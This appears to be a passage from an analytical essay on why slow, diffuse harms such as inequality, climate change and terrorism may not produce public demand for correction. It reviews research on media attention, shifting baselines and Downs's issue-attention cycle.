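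Two of the four people making this defence were defending their own result, though they drew most of their evidence from Grant and Lebo's simulations. They answer the charge that the method finds relationships where none exist, but they do less to establish cause, because the original study had 55 years of data from one country and many other things about American life changed in that time.

Two further studies weaken the original claim. Johnston and Newman (2015), in *Economic Inequality and U.S. Public Policy Mood Across Space and Time*, reported that it did not hold after important corrections to the statistical models. Wright (2018), in *The Political Implications of American Concerns About Economic Inequality*, instead asked whether demand for government action rises when people worry more about inequality. He built a yearly measure of national concern from 1966 to 2015. On one Gallup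 question used in the measure, the share expressing concern rose from 57 per cent in 2011 to 63 per cent in 2015. But greater concern did not increase support for government intervention in the economy, and some evidence suggested that it reduced support.

However, inequality itself had a positive long-run relationship with policy mood in Wright's models, which on the usual scale means that the public became more liberal as inequality grew. Researchers using similar data have therefore reported a negative effect, no effect and a positive effect.

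Kelly has since moderated his 2010 position. In an interview for Grossmann's podcast *Why Rising Inequality Doesn't Stimulate Political Action* (2021), he said there was no strong evidence that the public responds consistently in either direction, except that poorer people seemed to become less supportive of redistribution as inequality rose. This weaker claim still counts against the reply, which needs demand to rise. Bartels (2023) likewise writes that inequality has had "remarkably little traction" as an issue in American politics. He thinks that even Bernie Sanders's strong run for the 2016 Democratic nomination did little to change opinion on specific policies.

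McCall and Kenworthy (2009), who studied attitudes in the 1980s and 1990s, reject the view that Americans don't mind inequality. In her later book *The Undeserving Rich*, McCall argues that concern peaks when the rich prosper while other people struggle to find good jobs, fair pay and decent schools. She says people then want better opportunities and fairer wages more than redistribution through taxes and benefits. Studies that measure only support for redistribution could miss some of this demand.

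### Why the three cases differ

Four features help to explain why the public seems to have responded more clearly to crime than to the other two conditions.

| | Weak economy | Crime | Income inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do people meet it in daily life?** | Yes, if they or people close to them lose work | Some do, as victims or neighbours | Rarely, because the rich live apart |
| **Does a regular statistic report it?** | Yes, the unemployment rate | Yes, the crime rate | Yes, but the measures are less familiar |
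| **Is blame clear?** | Often disputed | Usually falls on the offender | Spread across many causes |
| **Does a known policy answer it?** | Yes, but it costs money when people feel poorer | Yes, longer sentences | Several, with no agreement on which |

Three cases cannot show how much each feature matters, but they do show that neither a regular statistic nor personal experience is enough to raise public demand for government action. Support for welfare fell in the Great Recession even though the unemployment rate is one of the best-known numbers in public life. Personal experience can change the views of the people who suffer without changing those of the majority.

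In experiments, the political scientists Meghan Condon and Amber Wichowsky asked thousands of Americans to imagine talking to someone richer or poorer than themselves. Those who compared themselves with someone richer rated their own status lower and became more supportive of food assistance, education spending and unemployment insurance. In some cases they also felt less able to influence politics. Those who compared themselves with someone poorer felt better about their own position, but their views on policy did not change.

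Condon argues that rising inequality makes people less likely to compare themselves with those who are richer. The rich increasingly live and socialise among themselves, so other people see less of them. Economic insecurity also encourages people to compare themselves with those worse off, because doing so is reassuring. The harm can therefore become harder to see as it gets worse, contrary to the assumption in the reply.

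The kind of statistic may also matter. Wright found that concern did not follow the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality across the whole range of incomes. He takes this as a sign that Americans are more aware of changes at the top than of changes in the overall distribution.

Voters can more easily see who is to blame for crime, and what government could do about it, than they can for a recession or inequality. They can blame a burglary on the burglar and easily understand a proposal for longer prison sentences. A recession has no equivalent culprit, and more generous welfare has an obvious drawback for people worried about the budget deficit. To decide what to ask for on inequality, a voter first has to choose among explanations such as trade, technology, taxes and weak unions.

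Inequality is the closest of the three to a slow, diffuse shift of power. It grows over decades without a sudden loss, and a person's share of total income can shrink even while her income rises. Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to notice, because no government publishes a yearly figure for how much influence ordinary people have, whereas economists can use national accounts to calculate the share of income that goes to the top tenth.

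### Demand for the wrong action

Even when worsening conditions raise demand for government action, people may demand something that does little good or causes a new harm. Crime in the United States was a real problem, the public wanted a response, and the government supplied one. As a result, Enns (2016) writes in *Democracy at work*, the country held almost 25 per cent of the world's prisoners with less than 5 per cent of its people. Eric Holder, the US attorney general, said in 2013 that "too many Americans go to too many prisons for far too long".

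Prison can prevent some crime, but it becomes less efficient as more people are imprisoned. Courts tend to lock up the most dangerous offenders first, so those added later would have committed fewer or less serious crimes. Beyond some point, spending the same money on police would prevent more crime. A voter who judges the policy by whether it sounds tough can't easily tell when that point has passed.

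Kelly gives the example of a group of Democrats in Congress who joined Republicans in the 1990s to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, which had restricted what banks could do. Some of them said that their poorer constituents were falling behind and needed the easier credit that deregulation would provide. Kelly counts financial deregulation among the policies that made inequality worse. He admits that his evidence on the Democrats' motives is not conclusive, but if he is right, they tried to relieve a growing harm and made it worse.

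## How slow harms are noticed or missed

People have to learn that something is getting worse before they can ask for any policy response. They learn it from the news or from their own lives. Both sources can fail when a harm grows slowly, because reporters have little to film and the people who live with the harm have time to get used to it.

### Which disasters reach the news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine High School massacre. American television networks covered the shooting heavily and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The American ambassador soon declared that storm a disaster, and its victims received aid.

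Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, begin with these two storms and ask whether coverage made the difference. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks' evening news covered about one in ten, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency to respond, gave relief in about one in five. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading, because severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may alert the press.

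Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for events that change news coverage of a disaster without changing the need for relief. The Olympic Games, for example, fill the news for two weeks but do not affect how many people a flood in Asia kills. They also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes a broadcast spends on its top three items. On the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, it reached 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

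During the Olympics, the networks were about 5 percentage points less likely to cover a disaster, and the government was about 6 points less likely to send relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. Coverage mattered most for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, raising their chance of relief by around 68 points, though with a large standard error of about 25. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some are certain to receive aid and many others have almost no chance of it.

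Eisensee and Strömberg found that news coverage affects what government does, but they could not tell whether it does so by raising public demand. Viewers may have lobbied for aid, or officials may have wanted good publicity.

The networks also strongly favoured some types of disaster over others. The last column of the table shows how many people a disaster of each type must kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person, all else being equal.

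| Disaster | Share covered | Average deaths, where recorded | Share receiving US relief | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volcano** | 30% | 853 | 27% | 1 |
| **Earthquake** | 33% | 1,522 | 21% | 2 |
| **Storm** | 14% | 646 | 17% | 280 |
| **Flood** | 9% | 170 | 22% | 674 |
| **Epidemic** | 2% | 249 | 12% | 1,696 |
| **Drought** | 4% | 18,657 | 30% | 2,395 |
| **Food shortage** | 3% | 4,293 | 13% | 38,920 |

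The paper's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 deaths for a drought, but its detailed results give roughly that figure for food shortages and a much lower one for droughts.

These ratios are enormous partly because extra deaths do little to attract coverage. In Eisensee and Strömberg's estimates, ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. The gap between a food shortage and a volcano is 64 points, so closing it takes more than four tenfold increases in deaths. This also makes the exact ratios less reliable than the ranking of disasters. The data include only 38 food shortages, and if the true gap were 10 points smaller, the ratio of 38,920 would fall to about 7,500.

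The method probably exaggerates the disadvantage of slow disasters. It counted only stories that networks broadcast between two days before a disaster and forty days after. That window works for an earthquake, but a drought has no obvious first day, and a report from the drought's sixth month would not count. Still, people who worked on disasters noticed the same bias. Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US Agency for International Development, wrote in 1995 that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes or volcanoes.

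The United States sent relief to 30 per cent of droughts and 21 per cent of earthquakes, even though the networks covered earthquakes about eight times as often. Droughts affect far more people, which may explain much of the difference. But the figures also suggest that officials can respond to a slow harm that television has largely missed, presumably because embassies and aid agencies learn about it in other ways.

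Eisensee and Strömberg expect the media to have less influence on domestic policy, because people know more about conditions in their own country from direct experience. A voter can notice that her own town is getting hotter without news coverage, though she may forget how cool it used to be.

### How quickly people get used to change

In a shifting baseline, people's sense of what is normal moves towards current conditions. The idea is familiar in fisheries research, where Daniel Pauly wrote about it in 1995. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens with weather.

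Researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. To gauge how remarkable people found the temperature, they counted the posts containing words about the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year from 1981 to 1990.

Some places and seasons had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, so two counties could have equally unusual weather but different recent histories. In counties that had been warmer than the 1980s average over the previous five years, people posted less about warm weather and more about cold weather than people elsewhere did.

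Moore and colleagues found that people at first posted more about the weather when a cold season was 3°C colder than it had been in the 1980s. The extra posts disappeared once a county had been that cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Unusual heat in humid places became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise. When the researchers also included drier places, the initial effect of heat was smaller and the results became very uncertain.

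People might have stopped commenting because they had found ways to cope, such as buying air conditioners. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had apparently stopped remarking on the temperature even though it still bothered them.

They then applied the estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections for the rest of this century. The United States becomes much hotter than it was in 1981 to 2010, but temperatures are only slightly higher than people expect under the shifting baseline, and in 26 per cent of years they are lower. The gap stays small because expectations rise with the temperature. If people judge the weather by what it was like about four years ago, and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, it will always be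 about 0.2°C warmer than they expect, even after several degrees of warming.

The evidence is limited because people may stop posting about heat once it is old news, even as they become more certain that the climate is changing. The posts also cover less than three years, so Moore and colleagues inferred how people adjust by comparing places with different histories, rather than following the same people over time. They limit their claim to average temperatures. People may find it harder to get used to storms, droughts, floods and wildfires.

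### When a growing harm never feels large

This example uses invented numbers to show how a shifting baseline can hide a harm completely. The baseline is the level of harm people regard as normal, which starts at zero and moves a fifth of the way towards the actual level each year. The harm people feel is the actual harm minus the baseline, and they react only if the felt harm is above 10. In one town the actual harm grows by 1 every year, while in another it jumps to 20 at once and stays there.

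| Years since the start | Gradual: actual harm | Gradual: felt harm | Sudden: actual harm | Sudden: felt harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 20 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.0 | 20 | 0.0 |

When harm grows gradually, felt harm stops rising once people adjust each year by as much as conditions worsen. They adjust by a fifth of what they feel, so felt harm can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5. After forty years, the town with gradual harm is twice as badly off as the town that suffered the sudden jump, but its residents have never reacted. Residents of the other town react immediately, but their felt harm drops below 10 in the fourth year, although conditions are still as bad as on the first day.

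More generally, if harm grows by g a year and people adjust by a share s of what they feel, the felt harm approaches

g / s

People therefore react to gradual harm only if it grows fast enough, however large it eventually becomes. With these numbers, it has to grow by more than 2 a year. At 2.5 a year, people would react in the eighth year.

This formula resembles g / b from the thermostatic model, but here the growth stops because people get used to their conditions, not because government does more. If P* rises with felt harm, it levels off while the actual harm continues to grow.

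The result depends heavily on the level at which people react. If they reacted to anything above 4, the gradual harm would pass that level in the eighth year and stay above it, while the sudden harm would fall below it in the same year. People would then keep complaining about the gradual harm, not the sudden one.

Real conditions also vary from year to year. Suppose the gradual harm has reached its ceiling of 5, and an unusually bad year adds another 6. People now feel 11 and react, but without the underlying trend, they would have felt only 6 and not reacted. People can therefore notice a slow harm through its worst years, so it matters how they respond to extreme weather.

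### Extreme weather and concern about the climate

Hot weather makes people more worried about climate change, but only slightly. Across 17 papers with about 83,000 participants, a temperature increase of 1°C raised worry by an average of 1.2 per cent, though results varied widely between studies. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* describes a review of 73 papers, many of which found no effect, especially those best designed to identify a cause.

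Some of the strongest associations between weather and climate concern come from asking people whether they have experienced unusual weather. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to notice or remember a hot summer. Studies that question the same people more than once can avoid part of this problem. *Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) used repeated measurements to study a hurricane's effect and found that concern rose.

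In the working paper *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) examined in more detail how long such effects last, combining daily local temperatures with a British survey that returns to the same people over many years. Because interviews take place throughout the year, some people happened to answer shortly after extreme heat and others did not. Extreme heat raised concern by about 3 per cent of its average level, and the effect disappeared within two to three months.

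He also compared people's answers in two rounds of the survey about six years apart. Concern rose, but by about 2 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, among the people most exposed to unusual heat than among comparable people with no exposure. Concern grew less among people who had lived through more hot spells.

This only partly fits the shifting-baseline account. If people simply became used to heat, repeated exposure should eventually stop affecting their concern, but it should not make concern grow more slowly than among people who escaped the heat. The slower growth was concentrated among homeowners and people who were already worried. Sansone's tentative explanation is that some people play down the threat because taking it seriously would be distressing or costly.

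The overall rise in concern also shows that people can become more worried even when their own experience contributes little. Even those most exposed to heat belonged to a population with growing concern, so something else, such as news, campaigns or scientific reports, must have influenced them.

Other results conflict more directly with the idea that people's baseline moves within a few years. The review *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs* describes three ten-year American studies in which rising summer temperatures were associated with greater belief in the immediate impacts and severity of climate change. In the 17 papers mentioned above, temperatures over longer periods also had larger effects than those over brief periods, but some of the longer periods may be only a season or a year, which is too short for people to have adjusted. Other research finds little or no effect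 from long-term warming.

### Political differences and the cause people see

The effect of weather depends on people's politics. In Sansone's data, the brief rise in concern after extreme heat occurred mainly among people who followed right-leaning media or supported more conservative parties. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* mentions several studies with a similar pattern and explains that conservatives have more room to change their minds, since people who are already very worried can hardly become more so.

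In the American study *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, party affiliation predicted how much attention people paid to information about carbon, while exposure to extreme weather did not. The difference between the parties was the same whether or not people had been exposed. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have experienced a recorded extreme event (48 per cent against 43 per cent), so lack of experience cannot explain the difference.

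Whether people who experience more extreme weather want more climate action also depends on whether they connect that weather with climate change. This is the conclusion of Climate Matters' *Linking climate and extreme weather*, a University of Hamburg blog post on research by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues.

### What makes slow change visible

The two-town example assumes that people compare today's conditions only with their recent experience. Anything that lets people compare them with earlier conditions can change the result.

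Records can make slow change noticeable because they compare the present with the most extreme value ever measured. A town's hottest day since 1900 remains the hottest even if residents have become used to warm summers. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that such days have an outsized influence on how hot people think it has been. A gradual trend keeps producing new records, so it can give reporters a series of sudden events to cover.

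Statistics with a fixed starting point preserve the whole trend. In the town where harm grows by 1 a year, a resident who compares each year with the first would see a difference of more than 10 in the eleventh year, while neighbours who judge by recent memory would feel a harm of less than 5. But publishing a number does not by itself raise demand for government action, and publishing the unemployment rate during the Great Recession did not raise it.

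A visible threshold, such as whether a lake freezes, turns a gradual change into a yes-or-no question. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people graphs of conditions in a fictional town from 1939 to 2019. Some saw the average winter temperature each year, and others saw whether the local lake had frozen. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although their graph did not include it.

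The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54).

A second experiment with 398 people suggests why this happens. Liu and colleagues asked participants whether the data changed sharply at some point. Seventy-three per cent of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures, although the underlying change was gradual in both cases. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model designed to detect sudden changes produced a similar error. It classed small shifts in temperature as ordinary variation, but was more likely to detect a change in the climate from a run of unfrozen winters.

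The effect also appeared in data from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7, but Liu and colleagues had chosen lakes with especially strong trends. Losing a frozen lake may also upset people more than a rise in temperature. When the researchers replaced the freezing labels with labels for temperatures above or below 29°F, the effect appeared only if the trend was unclear.

These experiments show that people notice slow change more readily when they see it as a series of events. People who looked at ordinary temperature graphs still gave an average rating well above the middle of the scale, so the experiments do not show that they missed the change altogether. The participants also saw eighty years of data in a few minutes, whereas people living beside a lake experience one winter at a time. Liu and colleagues leave open whether residents would get used to a lake that had stopped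 freezing. A yes-or-no measure of freezing also cannot show further warming once the lake never freezes.

Organisations can keep records of conditions that individuals have forgotten. An angling club that has weighed its members' catch every season since 1960 can show a new member that a good day's fishing today would once have been a poor one. The club can then complain about the decline even if most anglers are satisfied. An aid agency that monitors harvests can recognise a drought without waiting for television to cover it. But the club can only show how much has been lost since its records began. If it had started in 2010, after most of the fish had gone, its records would make the depleted river look normal.

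## Why public attention fades: the issue-attention cycle

People may lose interest in a river's decline even after seeing proof of it in an angling club's records. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely attend to any domestic problem for long, even when it is serious and unsolved. He was writing two years after the first Earth Day. Attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself, and he wanted to know how long the new interest would last.

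### The five stages

Downs's cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, in which a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups but few other people. He thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than when the public later took an interest, and gave poverty, racism and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, can then start the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened by the problem but confident that society can soon solve it. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of assuming that enough effort will solve social problems without any change to the structure of society. Leaders say that every problem has a solution because voters expect them to.

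Enthusiasm gives way to the third stage as people learn that a solution would require large groups to make sacrifices as well as pay more. Sacrifices are needed because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit people, often millions of them. Cars cause smog and congestion, but they also let millions of Americans travel as they please. New technology sometimes removes a harm without much sacrifice, and Downs says that Americans at first expect nearly every problem to be solved this way.

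In the fourth stage, interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and some get bored. Most feel a mixture of the three. The second reaction is similar to playing down the threat of climate change, which Sansone suggests some people do. By this time another issue has usually reached its own second stage and has the advantage of being new.

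The fifth, post-problem stage is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Unlike in the first stage, government may already have created agencies and programmes during the surge of attention, and these "almost always persist". Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration set up for its War on Poverty. Poverty had faded as a national issue by 1972, but the office still existed and many of its programmes had done well, with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively.

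Downs's account contradicts the claim that visible harm leads to its own correction, because he held that the public's sense of crisis depends less on real conditions than on this cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. If he was right, attention can collapse while the harm is still growing. His remarks on the fifth stage partly support the claim, since correction could continue after most people had stopped thinking about the problem.

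### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs did not expect every problem to follow this course. He named three characteristics that problems in the cycle generally have to some degree.

- Most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does. The minority can number in the millions, but it is usually less than 15 per cent of the population.
- The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. American motorists and the highway lobby, for example, gained from a ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport, which poor people in cities badly needed.
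- The problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Riots held the public's attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes dropped sharply once the coverage stopped.

The attention cycle can apply to a diffuse harm, even though such a harm falls on nearly everyone and so seems not to meet Downs's first condition. His reason for the condition is that most people do not suffer directly enough to keep their minds on the problem, and that is also true of a diffuse harm. A harm that is both widespread and painful should hold attention. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of Downs's essay, reports that economic conditions are a perennial answer when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, while other issues come and go.

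Pollution also fits the first condition poorly, because everyone breathes the air. According to the conservative American blog Power Line, Downs expected the cycle for environmental issues to last longer than most.

### What governments build during a surge

Downs relied on examples and his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in the records of the US federal government. They listed all 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them into new organisations, replacements, and abolitions without replacement. They then counted the changes by policy area and decade.

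Nearly every area had at least one clear peak. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, during the New Deal, and welfare and transport peaked in the 1960s. Environmental changes were the most concentrated, with none before 1960 and 67 per cent in the period from 1970. Natural resources had two busy periods, the 1930s and the 1970s, with few changes between them.

Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with Gallup's most-important-problem question, using 79 polls from 1935 to 1981. Respondents mentioned twelve of the policy areas. In seven, the organisational peak came in the same decade as the peak in public opinion, and in four, including the environment, it came in the following decade. Welfare was the only area where government reorganised first. This is roughly what we would expect if the reply is right, although data grouped by decade can't show which peak came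 first when both fell in the same decade.

To test Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after the cycle than before it, they compared activity before and after the peak. They report that activity in defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport was 66 per cent higher afterwards, on average. This average is less reliable than it seems because, by their own counts, education peaked in the last period they studied and so had no later period to compare. They also left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s, and used periods of different lengths, with the 1930s beginning in 1933 and the 1970s running to mid-1982. Dividing their counts by the number of years in each period gives the following rates for all five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

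| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | During the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | 1940s | 1.9 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| **International affairs** | 1940s | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| **Housing and urban affairs** | 1940s | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| **Welfare** | 1960s | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Transport** | 1960s | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Activity stayed above its old level in three areas and fell below it in two. But an agency that quietly does its job for thirty years adds to these counts only in its first year, so a low rate does not mean the institutions disappeared.

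The number of abolitions is a better guide to survival. Peters and Hogwood's tables contain 786 new organisations and 973 replacements, which leaves 312 abolitions. Government abolished about two organisations for every five it created. Some of those abolished, such as wartime agencies, had finished their work. In environmental policy, though, the tables show 15 creations from 1960 onwards, and the same subtraction gives 11 abolitions, all after 1970. The numbers are small, and a minor office counts the same as a major agency, but they suggest that "almost always persist" was too strong.

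Replacement was more common than abolition, especially just after a surge. Replacements made up 38 per cent of the changes in commerce in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood think that governments inevitably make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and have to fix them later. This gives the reply some support, because governments often revise a clumsy first attempt. Officials and the people a programme serves have reasons to press for repairs even after the wider public has moved on, though they may also resist changes that threaten their jobs or benefits.

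Peters and Hogwood found that Downs does not make clear whether people in his third stage realise the cost before or after government acts. The order affects how much a surge of public attention leaves behind. Suppose a town is alarmed by flooding. If the council creates a flood agency in the first month and residents learn the cost in the sixth, the agency already has staff, a budget and a legal duty when enthusiasm fades. If residents learn the cost first, they may lose interest before the council has created anything.

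### Less attention without less support

People can pay less attention to an issue without changing their minds about it. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, a review of the essay's place in policy research, distinguish opinion from attention. Opinion consists of the beliefs and preferences that people bring to an issue. Attention is the priority they give it among all the issues they might consider, reflected in the time and energy they spend thinking about it. Downs's cycle concerns attention, which is close to salience. The preferred level of policy in the thermostatic model, P*, is part of opinion and can stay the same while attention rises and falls.

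The political scientist Michael Kraft writes that in the early 1980s and again in the mid-1990s, American policymakers saw that the environment had become less salient to the public and wrongly concluded that people no longer supported environmental policy.

Polls from the years just after Downs's essay fit Kraft's account. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported two national surveys that asked people whether they would rather pay higher prices and taxes to protect the environment or pay lower prices and have more air and water pollution. The share who chose to pay more rose from 60 per cent in 1975 to 68 per cent in 1977. Under Downs's third and fourth stages, people should have become less willing to pay as they learned the cost.

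A later article in Resources offers a reason why support can outlast attention. Once a society agrees on a goal, people tend to leave the means to their elected representatives. Large majorities of Americans wanted government to clean up toxic waste, but most were unaware of the debate over renewing the law that paid for it. People can strongly want action without speaking up, but their silence leaves the details to whoever is still following the issue, which may be the companies that produced the waste.

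Attention can also come back. A Los Angeles Times columnist (1995) wrote that he had seen the media go through two full cycles on the environment, and that the first, after Earth Day in 1970, had lasted almost a decade. This is one journalist's impression, but a decade is a long time if the public loses interest as easily as the theory assumes.

By the end of the 1990s, concern seemed to have weakened. Immerwahr (1999) reviewed opinion research for the Public Agenda Foundation and concluded that people had become frustrated with invisible, long-term problems such as global warming, rather than apathetic. Downs's fourth stage includes both discouragement and boredom, and this frustration is closer to discouragement. Discouraged people might respond to a solution that looks likely to work, while bored people need a new reason to pay attention.

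### Terrorism after 2001

In October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. In August 2026, fewer than 1 per cent did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). Terrorist attacks are sudden and concentrated, so terrorism should have been among the easiest harms for the public to keep in mind.

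Terrorism meets only some of Downs's conditions. Few Americans suffered from it directly, and television coverage of it faded, but it did not result from arrangements that benefited most Americans. *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle* (Petersen 2010) nevertheless uses the cycle to explain why policymakers look for simple answers to international terrorism and why the public supports them.

Most of the decline came early. A Cato Institute paper by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, written about a decade and a half after the attacks, reports that the share naming terrorism as the top problem had not risen above 20 per cent since 2002. It was 7 per cent in a May 2005 CBS poll that Bellavita (2005) cites in *Changing Homeland Security*. He placed the issue on the edge of Downs's final stage until the London bombings that July briefly returned it to the second.

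Boredom is one possible explanation for the fall. People may also have come to think that the threat was smaller, or that government was doing enough about it.

The threat to any one person was small. Mueller and Stewart put an American's annual chance of being killed by a terrorist in the United States after 2001 at about one in 50 million, compared with one in 8,200 for a car crash. Nothing on the scale of the 2001 attacks happened again. Yet people did not report feeling much safer. The share who worried that they or a relative might become a victim was 58 per cent immediately after the attacks, fell to around 40 per cent by the end of 2001, and stayed there for about 15 years. Over 70 per cent thought another attack with heavy loss of life was likely soon, both in the aftermath of the 2001 attacks and in late 2013.

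Bellavita saw more reassurance in the polls than Mueller and Stewart did. In January 2005, 90 per cent of adults thought an attack in their own community unlikely. Both results can be right, since people can think an attack unlikely and still worry about it. But worry barely changed after the first few months, so a lower sense of threat cannot easily explain why attention fell so far between 2001 and 2005.

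There is better evidence that policy satisfied people. The government carried out its largest reorganisation in over half a century and had spent more than $100 billion on homeland security by 2005. In a poll that May, more than half of adults said it was placing the right amount of emphasis on the problem. In the thermostatic model, their relative preference, R, was zero. They may have been satisfied even if the policies did not work. Mueller and Stewart report that domestic security spending eventually grew by over $1 trillion without making Americans feel safer, and that Americans' confidence in the government's ability to prevent attacks was about the same in 2010 and 2013 as in 2002. We would expect this if the public responded to what government does and not to the results.

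Policy cannot account for all of the fall, because much of it happened before government had spent most of the money. Boredom may explain some of the rest, but it is hard to measure, and these polls included no question about it. The amount of alarming news may also have mattered. Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, found that media reports of official alerts and of messages from al-Qaeda's leaders significantly affected how threatened Americans felt. Mueller and Stewart, however, think officials mostly responded to public fear and did little to create it. If Nacos and colleagues are right, attention could have faded partly because the warnings became less frequent.

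Mueller and Stewart's polls show long-running worry, but they stop around 2016. People may have become less worried between then and 2026, when the figure was under 1 per cent.

The simplest explanation is that other problems displaced terrorism. After 2002, wars in the Middle East and then the economy dominated answers to the same question. In January 2026, 32 per cent of Americans named the government, Congress or politicians.

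### A finite pool of worry, or of attention

Psychologists' "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so when one fear grows, the others shrink. In a weaker version, only attention is limited, and people can stay worried about one problem while thinking about another. Both versions predict the same fall in the share of people who name an old problem as the most important, but they predict different answers when an interviewer asks directly whether the old problem still worries them.

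On that test, the evidence on terrorism supports the weaker version. The economy pushed terrorism down the list of top problems after 2008, but about 40 per cent of Americans continued to worry about becoming victims. Wlezien's finding that fear of the Soviet Union lowered support for social spending points towards the stronger version, because a new fear reduced demand as well as attention. But that result concerned budgets, and voters might have wanted less social spending to free money for defence while still worrying about the poor.

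The most-important-problem question exaggerates displacement, because it makes people choose among problems. In a poll of 1,000 people who each name one problem, 100 might name pollution. If a recession then leads 80 of them to name unemployment instead, pollution's share falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, even if all 100 are as worried about pollution as before. Gallup's pollsters knew of this difficulty during the Second World War, when they often asked for the most important problem "other than winning the war".

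The COVID-19 pandemic created good conditions for telling the two versions apart, because a new threat filled the news within weeks while climate change continued as before. A good test would compare the same people's answers about climate change in 2019 and 2020, and ask in 2020 how much they feared the virus. It would need the 2019 answers because a survey taken only during the pandemic would not show whether people had cared more about the climate beforehand. If worry is finite, the people who feared the virus most should show the largest fall in climate concern. If only attention is finite, they should talk and read less about the climate but report about as much worry about it as before.

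Public demand for correction can survive a loss of attention more easily than a loss of worry. If people still worry about an old problem after a newer one has drawn their attention away, they may press for action as soon as the newer one recedes. If they have stopped worrying, campaigners have to rebuild that concern. In either case, a legislator who looks only at the list of top problems will see no reason to act while attention is elsewhere.

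### One surge, several or none

A slow harm can avoid the decline in Downs's cycle because it never becomes prominent. Figures given by the Environmental Law Institute show why this is likely. Over fifty years the planet warmed by an average of 0.13°C a decade, and the world loses less than 1 per cent of its forests each year, although that is an area the size of Panama. Neither change has an obvious point at which people would become alarmed. Such a harm can remain in the pre-problem stage, when Downs thought conditions were usually at their worst and when government has set up nothing to deal with them.

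But public attention to the environment did surge, so slow harms can still attract surges of attention. A slow harm may go through the cycle several times, and whether this corrects it depends on how much lasting policy each surge produces. Suppose a harm grows so that controlling it takes 2 more units of policy each year, and the public becomes alarmed once every ten years. Each surge then has to produce at least 20 units of lasting policy. If each produces only 12, government will have supplied 36 units after thirty years, when 60 are needed.

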